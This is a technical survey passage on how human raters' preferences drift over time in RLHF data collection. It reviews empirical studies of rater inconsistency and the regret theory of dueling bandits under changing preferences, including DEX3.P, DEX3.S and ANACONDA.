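Some votes are random errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues model these in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) as a true vote that flips with a probability ε, which depends on the prompt and the two responses. If the true vote goes to the first response with probability p, the recorded vote does so with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.74. The oracle is still stationary because neither number depends on the round. It moves if the error rate changes. Doubling ε to 0.2 lowers the probability to 0.68, although the rater's opinion is the same (calculated for this reference). Error rates do change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly, then became much less accurate in the rest of the 200-image session. Such errors don't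 reverse any majority as long as ε stays below one half, but they shrink the reward differences that a model learns.

Votes also differ because raters disagree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert judgements on each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. This rate would be expected if, for every pair, 83% of experts favoured one report and 17% the other (calculated for this reference). Lasting disagreement leaves the oracle stationary if the developer keeps drawing raters at random from the same population.

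Changing the raters or their instructions breaks stationarity. Suppose 80% of the original raters prefer A to B, but only 40% of a new team do. Once the new team casts half the votes, A's chance of winning a vote drops from 80% to 60%, even though no rater has changed their mind. New instructions can have the same effect. If the developer records the team and the version of the instructions with each vote, a model can treat them as part of the prompt, which makes the oracle stationary again. The developer must then decide which team and instructions the final policy should follow.

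Finally, a person's own preferences can change. This always breaks the assumption of a fixed oracle for a model trained on that person alone. For a model trained on a pool of raters, only the net change matters, because the pool's vote probability stays the same if as many people switch from A to B as from B to A.

A rater can therefore answer the same question differently even if their preferences haven't changed. Someone with a constant 80% chance of choosing A will give two different answers 32% of the time when asked twice (calculated for this reference). Better evidence of a moving oracle would be answers that differ more often as the time between ratings grows, or that shift mostly in one direction.

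### Moral judgements repeated over days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, with eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order and layout. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart, and the 132 people who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average.

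For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured how often a person went against their own more frequent answer. The average was between 6% and 20%, and was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs. But a rater with a constant 80% chance of choosing one patient would also score about 20% over ten presentations (calculated for this reference). The measure combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency took days to appear.

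Two other results are better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). If each person's vote probabilities were constant, the predictions would still differ somewhat, but the differences wouldn't grow with the time between sessions.

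The second result is that the answers of less stable participants were harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons, and how well their session models agreed. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. These gaps don't prove drift, since people who answer at random are also hard to predict. However, when the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, the unstable group's error rose with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests. A constant level of randomness wouldn't produce that rise, but growing carelessness could.

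People who gave consistent answers to the repeated comparisons also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would probably want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow the other kind, but can't tell which it is from the choices alone.

### Other studies that ask the same person again

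Some of the same researchers had earlier run a smaller study with up to ten sessions over two weeks (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to RLHF because its participants compared two language-model answers to their own past questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again later. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people label dialogues for techniques of social influence, then relabel their first 30 texts after a two-week main round.

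| Study | People | Time between ratings | Result for identical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | About 45 hours between sessions | 6–20% of answers went against the person's usual choice |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second experiment | 52 | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | 12–14% did so on controversial comparisons, at most 1% on uncontroversial ones |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | Three days | People preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68%) |
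| Markiewicz and colleagues | 25 | Two to four weeks | Experts listed 3.27 consequences of the influence per text, up from 2.28; non-experts barely changed |

The 68% agreement for language-model answers is what would result if people favored one answer in each pair with a constant 80% probability every time they voted (calculated for this reference). Agreement was 74% when the person had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This also fits a stationary Bradley–Terry oracle, under which votes change most often when the two answers are nearly equal. But 75 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate change in preferences.

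Boerstler and colleagues argue that their participants changed how they decided. Models fitted to different sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of possible comparisons, against 89% for an artificial rater who always applied one rule. But a person who made random errors would also fall below 89%, even if their vote probabilities stayed constant, so the gap could come from noise rather than change.

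The experts in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues did shift in one direction, which random error would not explain. The researchers attribute the shift to learning, but they also held a session after the first round to answer annotators' questions, so clearer instructions may have contributed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) provides a smaller example. One annotator called 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, as if the annotator had started the second with a new standard.

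### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Raters may also discover what they care about while rating. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. Its participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but could not state them until they had graded some. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant scoring student essays added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays in which these seemed to matter.

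A new criterion doesn't necessarily mean a new oracle. The rater may always have disliked grammatical errors but had no reason to say so until one appeared. In the theory, the vote probability depends on the two responses, so it can differ between old and new responses without any change in the oracle. The oracle has moved only if the rater would now vote differently on an *old* pair. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt, asking how much of the observed drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown. Resolving it would require showing people the earlier outputs again. (If the model's outputs do change people's standards, the learner is itself moving the oracle, which a later section takes up.)

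*Who Validates the Validators?* also reports a participant who gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading for consistency can hide a change of mind from anyone who looks only at the labels.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

The longest record comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Visitors could choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

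For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, so new visitors don't fully explain it. It persisted after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

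Raters' choices of the winning model did not show the same drift. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). This is reassuring for RLHF theory, which relies on relative votes. Developers who also collect absolute labels, such as whether an answer is acceptable, have more reason to worry about drift.

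The result doesn't rule out changes large enough to matter, though. Given the standard error, the trend could be as large as about a quarter of a point a month in either direction, or nearly two points between January and mid-August (calculated for this reference). In the two-response model used earlier to estimate the regret from one small change, a shift of about one point halfway through 100,000 rounds was enough to add more regret than all the voting noise. The Arena trend is also an average over many prompts. If voters came to prefer shorter answers to coding questions and longer ones to medical questions, the changes could cancel in the average, but V_T would still include both.

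### How long real campaigns last

The repeated-rating studies cover days or a few weeks, whereas large collection campaigns have lasted months. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches totaling more than a million comparisons. During that time, Meta added annotators, and the existing ones became more familiar with the task. The share of comparisons rated as nearly tied rose sharply, which Meta attributes to better models whose answers were harder to tell apart. A fixed oracle could produce the same rise, since the responses had changed. The new annotators challenge the assumption of fixed preferences more directly, because their preferences may have differed from those of the original annotators.

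Pooling is also common in practice. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes mixing new comparisons with existing ones and retraining the preference models on the combined data.

Meta has published more detail about a later campaign in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat, developed from January 2024 into 2025. The team tested reward models on four batches of human comparisons dated from 23 September to 29 December 2024. On comparisons from existing conversations, the reward model trained on data up to September predicted 72.5% of that month's votes but only 57.5% of December's. This drop could reflect a change in the raters or in the conversations and responses.

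A model trained on all four batches predicted 74.2% of the votes in both the September and the December batch. If raters had reversed their views on similar responses, one model would have had trouble fitting both. Nie and colleagues attribute this result to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a large model might distinguish the periods by the style of their responses and learn separate preferences for each. A direct test would be to have December's raters judge September's pairs.

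After one version of the model used too many emoji, the team adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of data for the next versions. If the new guidelines included a penalty for emoji, an annotator whose own taste had not changed could vote differently on the same two responses before and after the change.

### When the oracle really is fixed

Many experiments on iterative DPO and Nash learning avoid the problem by taking their labels from a frozen model, as Dong and colleagues and Nan and colleagues did. Such experiments can show whether an algorithm learns efficiently from a fixed oracle but not whether people behave like one. (Some researchers instead simulate drift by changing the reward model on purpose, as a later section describes.)

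Production systems often combine human raters with a fixed oracle. Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human comparisons. This oracle is fixed during each training run, and any change in the annotators reaches the policy when the developer retrains the reward model. A language model used as a judge is a fixed oracle only if its version stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite an earlier finding that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March.

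Human raters' preferences may also be nearly stationary in a short campaign. If the same team follows the same instructions for a few days, opinions have little time to change, and the evidence suggests that people rarely contradict themselves when one response is clearly better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many votes don't express real preferences, but even they accept that judgements about clear differences in quality probably do. Close calls are less stable, and Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that they become more common as training improves the model.

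### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published an estimate of V_T for a real RLHF campaign. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets, so V_T can't be estimated from them. To measure drift, a developer would have to include the same set of comparisons in every batch and record who judged them and under which instructions.

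Even then, V_T would be hard to estimate, because it uses the largest change in any vote probability and a developer can repeat only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. Sampling noise would also inflate the estimate. Suppose 100 raters judge one evenly split pair in each of 14 weekly batches, and the true probability never changes. The absolute differences between successive weeks' vote shares would still add up to about 0.73 on average, when the correct total is zero. Reliably detecting a shift of two percentage points on that pair would take roughly 9,800 votes before the change and as many after it (the 0.73 and 9,800 figures were calculated for this reference). Averaging over many repeated pairs would take far fewer votes on each, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

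## What can be guaranteed when preferences are allowed to change?

The most complete guarantees for changing preferences are for the dueling bandit, with K fixed responses and no prompts. Saha and Gupta let the table of vote probabilities, P_t, change in every round. Their algorithm DEX3.P has static regret of order √(KT) for any sequence of tables, and DEX3.S has dynamic regret bounded in terms of S or V_T. Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve much on the dynamic regret bounds.

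### DEX3.P: two learners that duel

DEX3.P runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm based on exponential weights. One copy, the row player, chooses the first response in each duel, and the column player chooses the second. Each player keeps a weight W(k) for every response k, starting at 1. A round has four steps:

1. Each player draws a response at random, choosing k with probability p(k) = (1−γ)·W(k)/ΣW + γ/K.
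2. The rater votes. The player whose response won scores 1, and the other scores 0.
3. Each player estimates a score for every response. The estimate ĝ(k) is (score + β)/p(k) for the response it drew and β/p(k) for the others.
4. Each player multiplies W(k) by exp(η·ĝ(k)).

Dividing by p(k) corrects for how rarely a player draws response k. If the player draws k a tenth of the time, each win counts as ten, so the estimate is right on average, apart from a small bonus, β/p(k). The bonus is largest for rarely drawn responses and makes it less likely that chance losses leave their estimates too low. The γ/K term ensures that the player keeps trying every response.

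With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the theorem's settings are η ≈ 0.00024, β ≈ 0.00048 and γ ≈ 0.0048. Even a response that always loses is then drawn about 480 times by each player, and a single win raises its weight by at most 65% (calculated for this reference).

Ailon and colleagues had proposed this arrangement, called *sparring*, in 2014 but proved no regret bound for it. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes it as equivalent to self-play in a zero-sum game, the approach that Nash learning is based on.

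### Why the static bound holds for any preferences

Write a_t and b_t for the row and column players' choices. Each player has its own regret against a fixed response j:

$$R^{\text{row}}(j)=\sum_t\big[P_t(j,b_t)-P_t(a_t,b_t)\big],\qquad R^{\text{col}}(j)=\sum_t\big[P_t(j,a_t)-P_t(b_t,a_t)\big].$$

In every round, P_t(a_t,b_t) and P_t(b_t,a_t) add up to one. The static regret of the pair against j is therefore the average of the two:

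$$\mathrm{SR}_T(j)=\tfrac12\big[R^{\text{row}}(j)+R^{\text{col}}(j)\big].$$

Suppose j would beat the row player's choice 70% of the time and the column player's choice 60% of the time, and the row player's choice beats the column player's 55% of the time. The row player's regret for the round is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the column player's is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Their average equals the dueling regret, ½(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.15 (calculated for this reference).

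This identity involves one round's table at a time, so it holds even if the table changes between rounds. The remaining step is to bound a single player's regret. As in Nash learning, the analysis already allows rewards to change with the opponent's choices, so it needs no new argument to cover a rater who changes their mind.

The analysis tracks a player's total weight. The total is at least as large as the weight of j, which grows exponentially with j's estimated score. But the total can grow only about as fast as the player's own score allows. So if j scores well over the run, the player must score nearly as well. Leaving out constants, the difference is at most

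$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta KT.$$

The first term is the regret from starting with equal weights, and the second is the regret from noise in the estimates and forced exploration. Setting η near √(ln K/(KT)) balances them, and Saha and Gupta prove that static regret is O(√(KT)·ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1−2δ.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, removed the logarithm by giving the two players a different bandit algorithm. For any sequence of tables, expected static regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1. If the preferences are stationary and have a Condorcet winner, the same algorithm's regret grows only like log T. For example, if the best of ten responses beats each of the others 60% of the time, then after 100 million rounds the general bound is about 126,000 and the stationary one about 7,800 (calculated for this reference). An algorithm that handles changing preferences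 can therefore still perform well when they stay fixed. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the general bound to rounds with more than two options, at most doubling it.

### Serving the average rater

The static bound also holds against any fixed random mixture of responses, because regret is linear in the comparator. Saha and Gupta point out that one such mixture is the von Neumann winner of the time-averaged table, P̄ = (1/T)ΣP_t. DEX3.P therefore does nearly as well over the run as the best policy for an "average rater".

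That average rater may resemble nobody. Suppose raters want long answers in the first half of the run and short ones in the second, with medium answers always their second choice:

| Duel | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium beats long | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Medium beats short | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Long beats short | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Medium is the Condorcet winner of the averaged table, although raters never like it best. A learner that always gives medium answers has zero static regret but a dynamic regret of 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds (calculated for this reference).

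The average also depends on the collection schedule. If the developer collects twice as many votes in March as in April, the March raters count twice as much.

The guarantee covers the learner's choices during the run, not a single policy made by averaging them. Dudík and colleagues show that the row player's average policy is close to a von Neumann winner, but only when the preference tables are drawn independently from one distribution. Averaging can fail when preferences change, as it can in Nash learning.

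### DEX3.S: keeping neglected responses within reach

Exponential weights add up a response's estimated scores over the whole run, giving old and new rounds equal influence. Suppose a response scores 0.2 less per round than the leader for 500,000 rounds and then 0.2 more. With plain exponential weights, it needs another 500,000 rounds to catch up, as with pooled votes. (The β bonus in DEX3.P shortens the delay somewhat by favouring neglected responses.)

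DEX3.S changes only the weight update:

$$W_{t+1}(k)=W_t(k)\,e^{\eta\hat g_t(k)}+e\alpha\sum_{j}W_t(j),\qquad \alpha=\frac1T.$$

In every round, each response receives a small share of the player's total weight, so no response's share can fall much below e/T (about 2.7 millionths for a million rounds). Since weights grow exponentially, even a response with a share this small can catch up fairly quickly once it starts to win. With ten responses and the settings for one change, the response in the example catches up within about 143,000 rounds, ignoring chance variation (calculated for this reference).

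To bound dynamic regret, Saha and Gupta divide the run into S stretches, each with one fixed comparator. (S here counts stretches, so it is one more than the number of changes.) At the start of a stretch, the new comparator has at least about 1/T of the weight, so each player pays roughly ln T/η to adjust. Over all the stretches, regret is of order

$$\frac{S\ln T}{\eta}+\eta KT.$$

Setting η = √(S/(KT)) gives a bound of order √(SKT), up to logarithmic factors. A developer who doesn't know S can set η = 1/√(KT) instead, but the bound then rises to S√(KT).

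The theorem counts changes in the comparator rather than in the table, so it avoids the overcounting that Kleine Buening and Saha criticise. But tuning DEX3.S still requires knowing the number of comparator changes in advance. A later section covers methods that don't need this number.

### The bound for slow drift

When preferences drift a little in every round, the best response may change too often for a bound based on S to be useful. The bound based on V_T follows an argument in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014), which studies ordinary bandits, where the learner picks one option and sees a numerical reward. Using more old observations reduces noise but increases the risk of bias.

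To adapt the argument to duels, divide the run into intervals of L rounds. DEX3.S doesn't restart at these boundaries, which exist only in the proof. There are two costs:

- **Drift within intervals.** If vote probabilities move by V_I in an interval, a response that was best at some point in it stays within 2V_I of the best one throughout. Over all intervals, using one comparator per interval adds at most 2V_T·L to the regret.
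- **Learning in each interval.** With T/L intervals, the bound for S stretches gives about √(KT·T/L) = T√(K/L).

Longer intervals raise the first cost and lower the second. They balance at L ≈ K^(1/3)(T/V_T)^(2/3), which gives

$$\mathrm{DR}_T\approx V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

The full theorem also has a smaller term, which matters only when V_T is close to zero. The learner again needs to know V_T in advance to set η.

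Here are the bounds for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, without constants or logarithms (calculated for this reference):

| Comparator | Bound | Total regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed response | √(KT) | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| One response per stretch, S = 10, known | √(SKT) | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| One response per stretch, S = 10, unknown | S√(KT) | 31,600 | 0.032 |
| Best response in every round, V_T = 10, known | V_T^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 46,000 | 0.046 |

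An average of 0.046 means that the comparator would beat the learner's choices 54.6% of the time.

For the earlier reversal from 0.7 to 0.3, which has two stretches, the S bound is about 4,500 and the V_T bound about 16,000 (calculated for this reference).

The omitted factors are large. For S = 10 and a failure probability of 5%, the terms in Saha and Gupta's proof add up to roughly 250,000 (calculated for this reference). Regret can't exceed 500,000 in a million rounds, so the theorem is of little use for bounding regret in a run of this size and is more useful for understanding how regret grows.

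A developer who knows when the changes occur, perhaps because they coincide with new instructions to raters, can get a better guarantee by restarting Saha and Gaillard's algorithm at each change. Expected dynamic regret is then at most 4√(SKT) + S, or about 40,000 in the same example (derived for this reference).

#### Cyclic preferences

Saha and Gupta state the V_T bound for every changing comparator and every kind of preference table. This is too broad, as a counterexample constructed for this reference shows. Suppose that in every round A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Whatever two responses the learner picks, some response has an advantage of at least 1/12 over the pair. If the comparator may choose after seeing the pair, every learner therefore has a dynamic regret of at least T/12, even though the preferences never change.

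The proof fails at the claim that one response stays nearly best throughout an interval, because in a cycle the best response depends on the opponent. The claim holds if, in every round, some response does at least as well as all the others against every opponent. The Bradley–Terry model guarantees this, because the response with the highest reward is the most likely to beat any opponent. The static bound and the bound for S stretches don't need this condition, since their comparators stay fixed throughout each stretch.

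### Why no algorithm can do much better

The lower bounds use preferences that are hard to learn and that change as soon as a learner could have learned them. Saha and Gupta divide the run into stretches and choose a hidden winner at random for each, so nothing learned in one stretch helps to find the next winner. The hidden winner beats every other response with probability ½ + ε. A decoy, which is the same in every stretch, beats every response except the hidden winner, also with probability ½ + ε. The remaining responses tie with one another.

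Finding the hidden winner takes about K/ε² votes. A stretch has T/S rounds, so with ε near √(SK/T), the learner can't find the winner reliably before it changes. It then loses about ε per round, for a total of

$$\varepsilon T\approx\sqrt{SKT}.$$

With K = 10, S = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ε is 0.01. The hidden winner receives 51% of the votes in its duels and changes every 100,000 rounds, which is about as long as an algorithm needs to find it. Ignoring constants, the resulting regret is 10,000, which matches the upper bound (calculated for this reference). The value of ε printed in the proof makes the lower bound negative, but a smaller multiple of √(SK/T) fixes this.

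When V_T is limited, each change of winner also uses up some of the permitted variation. In the hardest case for V_T = 10, the winner gets about 54.6% of the votes and changes about every 4,600 rounds, or about 215 times in the run. The regret is again about 46,000. Every table in this construction satisfies the condition that cycles violate, so the lower bound also applies to the cases that the upper bound's proof covers.

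Collecting several votes on each comparison reduces noise, but changing preferences cause regret even without noise. A response the learner has stopped trying may have improved, and the learner can't find out without trying it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates this problem from the effect of noise for ordinary bandits. With maximum noise, the bound has the same V_T^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3) term as for duels. Regret of order √(K·V_T·T) is unavoidable even without noise when V_T is at least 1. That is about 10,000 for the values in the table (calculated for this reference).

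### What the simulations show

Saha and Gupta compared both algorithms with random choice and with REX3, an earlier dueling-bandit algorithm. They used simulated preferences and averaged the results over ten runs of each setting.

In the static test, every entry of a ten-response preference table took a small random step each round. Over runs of 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, the regret of both DEX3.P and REX3 grew like √T, and DEX3.P did better in long runs. V_T would be near 5,000 in the longest run, which makes the V_T bound about 370,000, against a maximum possible regret of 500,000 (calculated for this reference). The test therefore shows that a learner can compete with a fixed response even when raters' preferences change so fast that tracking them is almost impossible.

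The first test of dynamic regret divided the run into ten equal stretches and changed the preference table only between them. DEX3.S's regret grew like √T, but it was only slightly better than DEX3.P and REX3 in long runs. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the initial probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, so the best response may rarely have changed. The second test spread a total variation of 10 over the run. Regret grew like T^(2/3), as the theorem predicts, but REX3, which has no dynamic guarantee, came close to DEX3.S. The experiments support the predicted growth rates more than they show a practical benefit from sharing weights. They did not include human votes or a learner that fits one model to pooled votes.

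### An error floor under constant drift

The usual conversion from regret to sample complexity gives the following for K = 10 and ε = 0.01, without constants or logarithms (calculated for this reference):

- With a fixed comparator, K/ε² comparisons, or 100,000.
- With S = 10 stretches, SK/ε² comparisons, or 1 million.
- With a total variation of V_T = 10, KV_T/ε³ comparisons, or 100 million.

These figures assume that S and V_T stay the same as the run gets longer. If the raters keep changing, a longer run also contains more change. Suppose that vote probabilities move by v per comparison on average, so that V_T = vT. Then

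$$\frac{\mathrm{DR}_T}{T}\approx\frac{(K\cdot vT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{T}=(Kv)^{1/3}.$$

T cancels, so collecting comparisons for longer doesn't reduce the average shortfall. Because the lower bound has the same form, no algorithm can guarantee an average below a constant multiple of (Kv)^(1/3). Besbes and colleagues conclude that ordinary bandits have the same limitation, since regret grows in proportion to T if the permitted variation does. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) calls this long-run average the "regret rate".

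The cube root arises because preferences drift while the learner collects votes. Detecting an advantage of ε among K responses takes about K/ε² votes, and preferences move by vK/ε² in that time. When that movement reaches ε, which happens at ε = (Kv)^(1/3), the oldest votes are too out of date to help. For each rate of drift, the table gives the floor for ten responses and the number of recent votes that are useful (calculated for this reference).

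| Comparisons per percentage point of drift | Floor on average shortfall | Useful recent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 460,000 |

Halving the floor requires drift eight times slower. The same exponents appear in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which studies classification when the correct labels drift. Its error bound grows with the cube root of the drift rate, and its algorithm learns from windows whose length is the drift rate to the power −2/3.

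The lower bound on regret assumes the worst case, in which changes in preferences keep altering which response is best and the learner can't predict them. Regret can be smaller if raters' opinions drift without changing the best response, or if they follow a steady trend that the learner can extrapolate.

A developer can also lower the floor by collecting comparisons faster. Opinions probably change with calendar time, so collecting more comparisons per week reduces the drift per comparison. At the pace of Meta's Llama 2 campaign, about 71,000 comparisons a week, the floor for ten responses to a single prompt would be about 0.011 if opinions drifted by one percentage point a week. If Meta divided the comparisons equally among 1,000 unrelated prompts, the floor would be ten times as high, about 0.11 (calculated for this reference).

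## Can a method adapt without knowing how much preferences will change?

DEX3.S achieves its best bounds only when it is given S or V_T before the first vote, and nobody appears to have measured either for a real RLHF campaign. Later algorithms test for changes during the run instead, but they need stricter conditions on the preferences or a different definition of the best response.

### The cost of a wrong guess

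A developer could guess S. If the true number of stretches is S and the guess is S′, the bound for DEX3.S is about

$$\Big(\frac{S}{\sqrt{S'}}+\sqrt{S'}\Big)\sqrt{KT},$$

without logarithms. Guessing 100 when preferences never change makes the bound about five times as large as the right guess would. So does guessing 1 when there are 100 stretches (calculated for this reference). With too high a guess, the learner reacts to noise and keeps trying poor responses. With too low a guess, it follows changes slowly.

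*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) explains why no single exploration rate suits both static and dynamic regret in ordinary bandits. To keep static regret near √T, a learner can try options that look poor in only about 1/√T of its rounds. To keep dynamic regret near √(ST), it generally has to try them in about √(S/T) of its rounds. For a million rounds and S = 100, those shares are 0.1% and 1%.

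The conflict is unavoidable if an adversary can react to the learner's choices, because it can improve a neglected option and then withdraw the improvement as soon as the learner tries it. Qian and Wei prove that static regret times dynamic regret is then at least of order ST. In the same example, a learner with static regret near 1,000 would have dynamic regret of at least about 100,000, ten times what a learner built for tracking can achieve (calculated for this reference, ignoring constants). If the changes don't depend on the learner's choices, one algorithm can achieve both rates, at least when S is known and the feedback has no noise. The gains from extra exploration then offset the regret it adds whenever it finds an option that has become better than the usual favourite.

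### How ANACONDA detects a change

ANACONDA, the algorithm of Kleine Buening and Saha, was the first for dueling bandits to achieve near-optimal dynamic regret without knowing how often preferences change. It works by elimination, comparing responses at random and dropping those that lose too much. Elimination alone fails when preferences move, because a dropped response gets no more votes even if raters come to like it. ANACONDA therefore brings dropped responses back for trial periods, or *replays*, at random times:

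1. An episode starts with all K responses in a "good" set.
2. In each round, the algorithm draws two responses at random from those in play, and the rater votes.
3. The algorithm drops a response if, over any n consecutive rounds, another response's estimated lead over it adds up to more than about K√n·log T. A lead is the vote probability minus one half.
4. In round s of the episode, for each length m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, a replay of m rounds starts with probability 1/√(ms). It puts all K responses back in play and begins eliminating afresh. Any response that fails in a replay also leaves the good set.
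5. When the good set is empty, the algorithm starts a new episode.

With high probability, a response that is the Condorcet winner throughout an episode never fails, so an empty good set means the winner has changed.

The replay probabilities balance the regret from missing a change against the regret from looking for one. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm needs about K²/δ² rounds to detect a lead of δ. If the winner changes s rounds into an episode, a replay of that length starts after about K√s/δ more rounds on average. The learner loses about δ per round while it waits, or about K√s whatever the size of δ. With K = 10 responses, a lead of 0.1 and a change after 100,000 rounds, the wait is about 32,000 rounds and the loss about 3,200. Replays add limited regret because long ones are rare. A run of T rounds has about 2√(T/m) replays of length m, and each adds at most about K√m regret, so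 the replays of each length add at most about 2K√T (derived for this reference).

Kleine Buening and Saha prove that

$$\mathrm{DR}_T\le c\,\log^3(T)\,K\sqrt{(S^{\mathrm{CW}}+1)\,T},$$

where S^CW counts only changes of the Condorcet winner and c is a constant. The theorem requires a Condorcet winner in every round. For ten responses, a million rounds and nine changes, the bound is 31,600 without constants and logarithms. That equals the bound for DEX3.S when S is unknown, and is about three times its bound when S is known. With 99 changes, ANACONDA's bound is 100,000, compared with 316,000 for DEX3.S without S (calculated for this reference).

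### Which changes matter?

Even S^CW can overstate how much preferences change. Suppose the two best of ten responses swap places every round, and the better one always leads by only 0.001. Over a million rounds, the winner changes almost a million times, so ANACONDA's bound is useless. Yet a learner that plays the same one of the two every round has a total regret of only about 500.

Kleine Buening and Saha therefore adapt a stricter measure from ordinary bandits. A response a has *significant regret* between rounds s₁ and s₂ if

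$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\Big[P_t(a^*_t,a)-\tfrac12\Big]\ge\sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)},$$

where a\*_t is the Condorcet winner in round t. The right side is roughly the regret that learning would cost over those rounds even with fixed preferences. A *significant shift* occurs once every response has had significant regret at some time since the previous shift. Until then, at least one response is still safe to play throughout.

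With ten responses, a lead of 0.05 becomes significant after 4,000 rounds and a lead of 0.01 after 100,000. The two swapping responses produce no significant shift in a million rounds, because a loss of 500 is well below the threshold of about 3,160 (calculated for this reference).

### An impossibility theorem with three responses

Ideally, an algorithm's regret would depend only on the number of significant shifts. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves that no algorithm can achieve this if the only assumption is that every round has a Condorcet winner.

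Let the three responses be a short, a medium and a long answer, in that order. In each round, a fair coin selects one of two preference tables:

$$P^+=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\epsilon&1\\ \tfrac12-\epsilon&\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\epsilon\\ 0&\tfrac12-\epsilon&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^-=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12-\epsilon&0\\ \tfrac12+\epsilon&\tfrac12&\tfrac12-\epsilon\\ 1&\tfrac12+\epsilon&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

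Under P⁺, raters always choose the short answer over the long one, but barely notice a difference of one step in length. Under P⁻, they always choose the long answer over the short one, and again barely notice one step. The medium answer always trails the winner by only ε, which is less than 1/√T, so it is safe for the whole run and no shift counts as significant.

The learner can't find this safe answer. Short beats long with probability 1 or 0, depending on the coin, which averages to ½. In each of the other pairs, one answer beats the other with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, which also averages to ½. Every vote is therefore equally likely to go either way, whichever two answers the learner compares. If the medium and long answers trade places in both tables, the long answer becomes the safe one, but the votes have the same distribution, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

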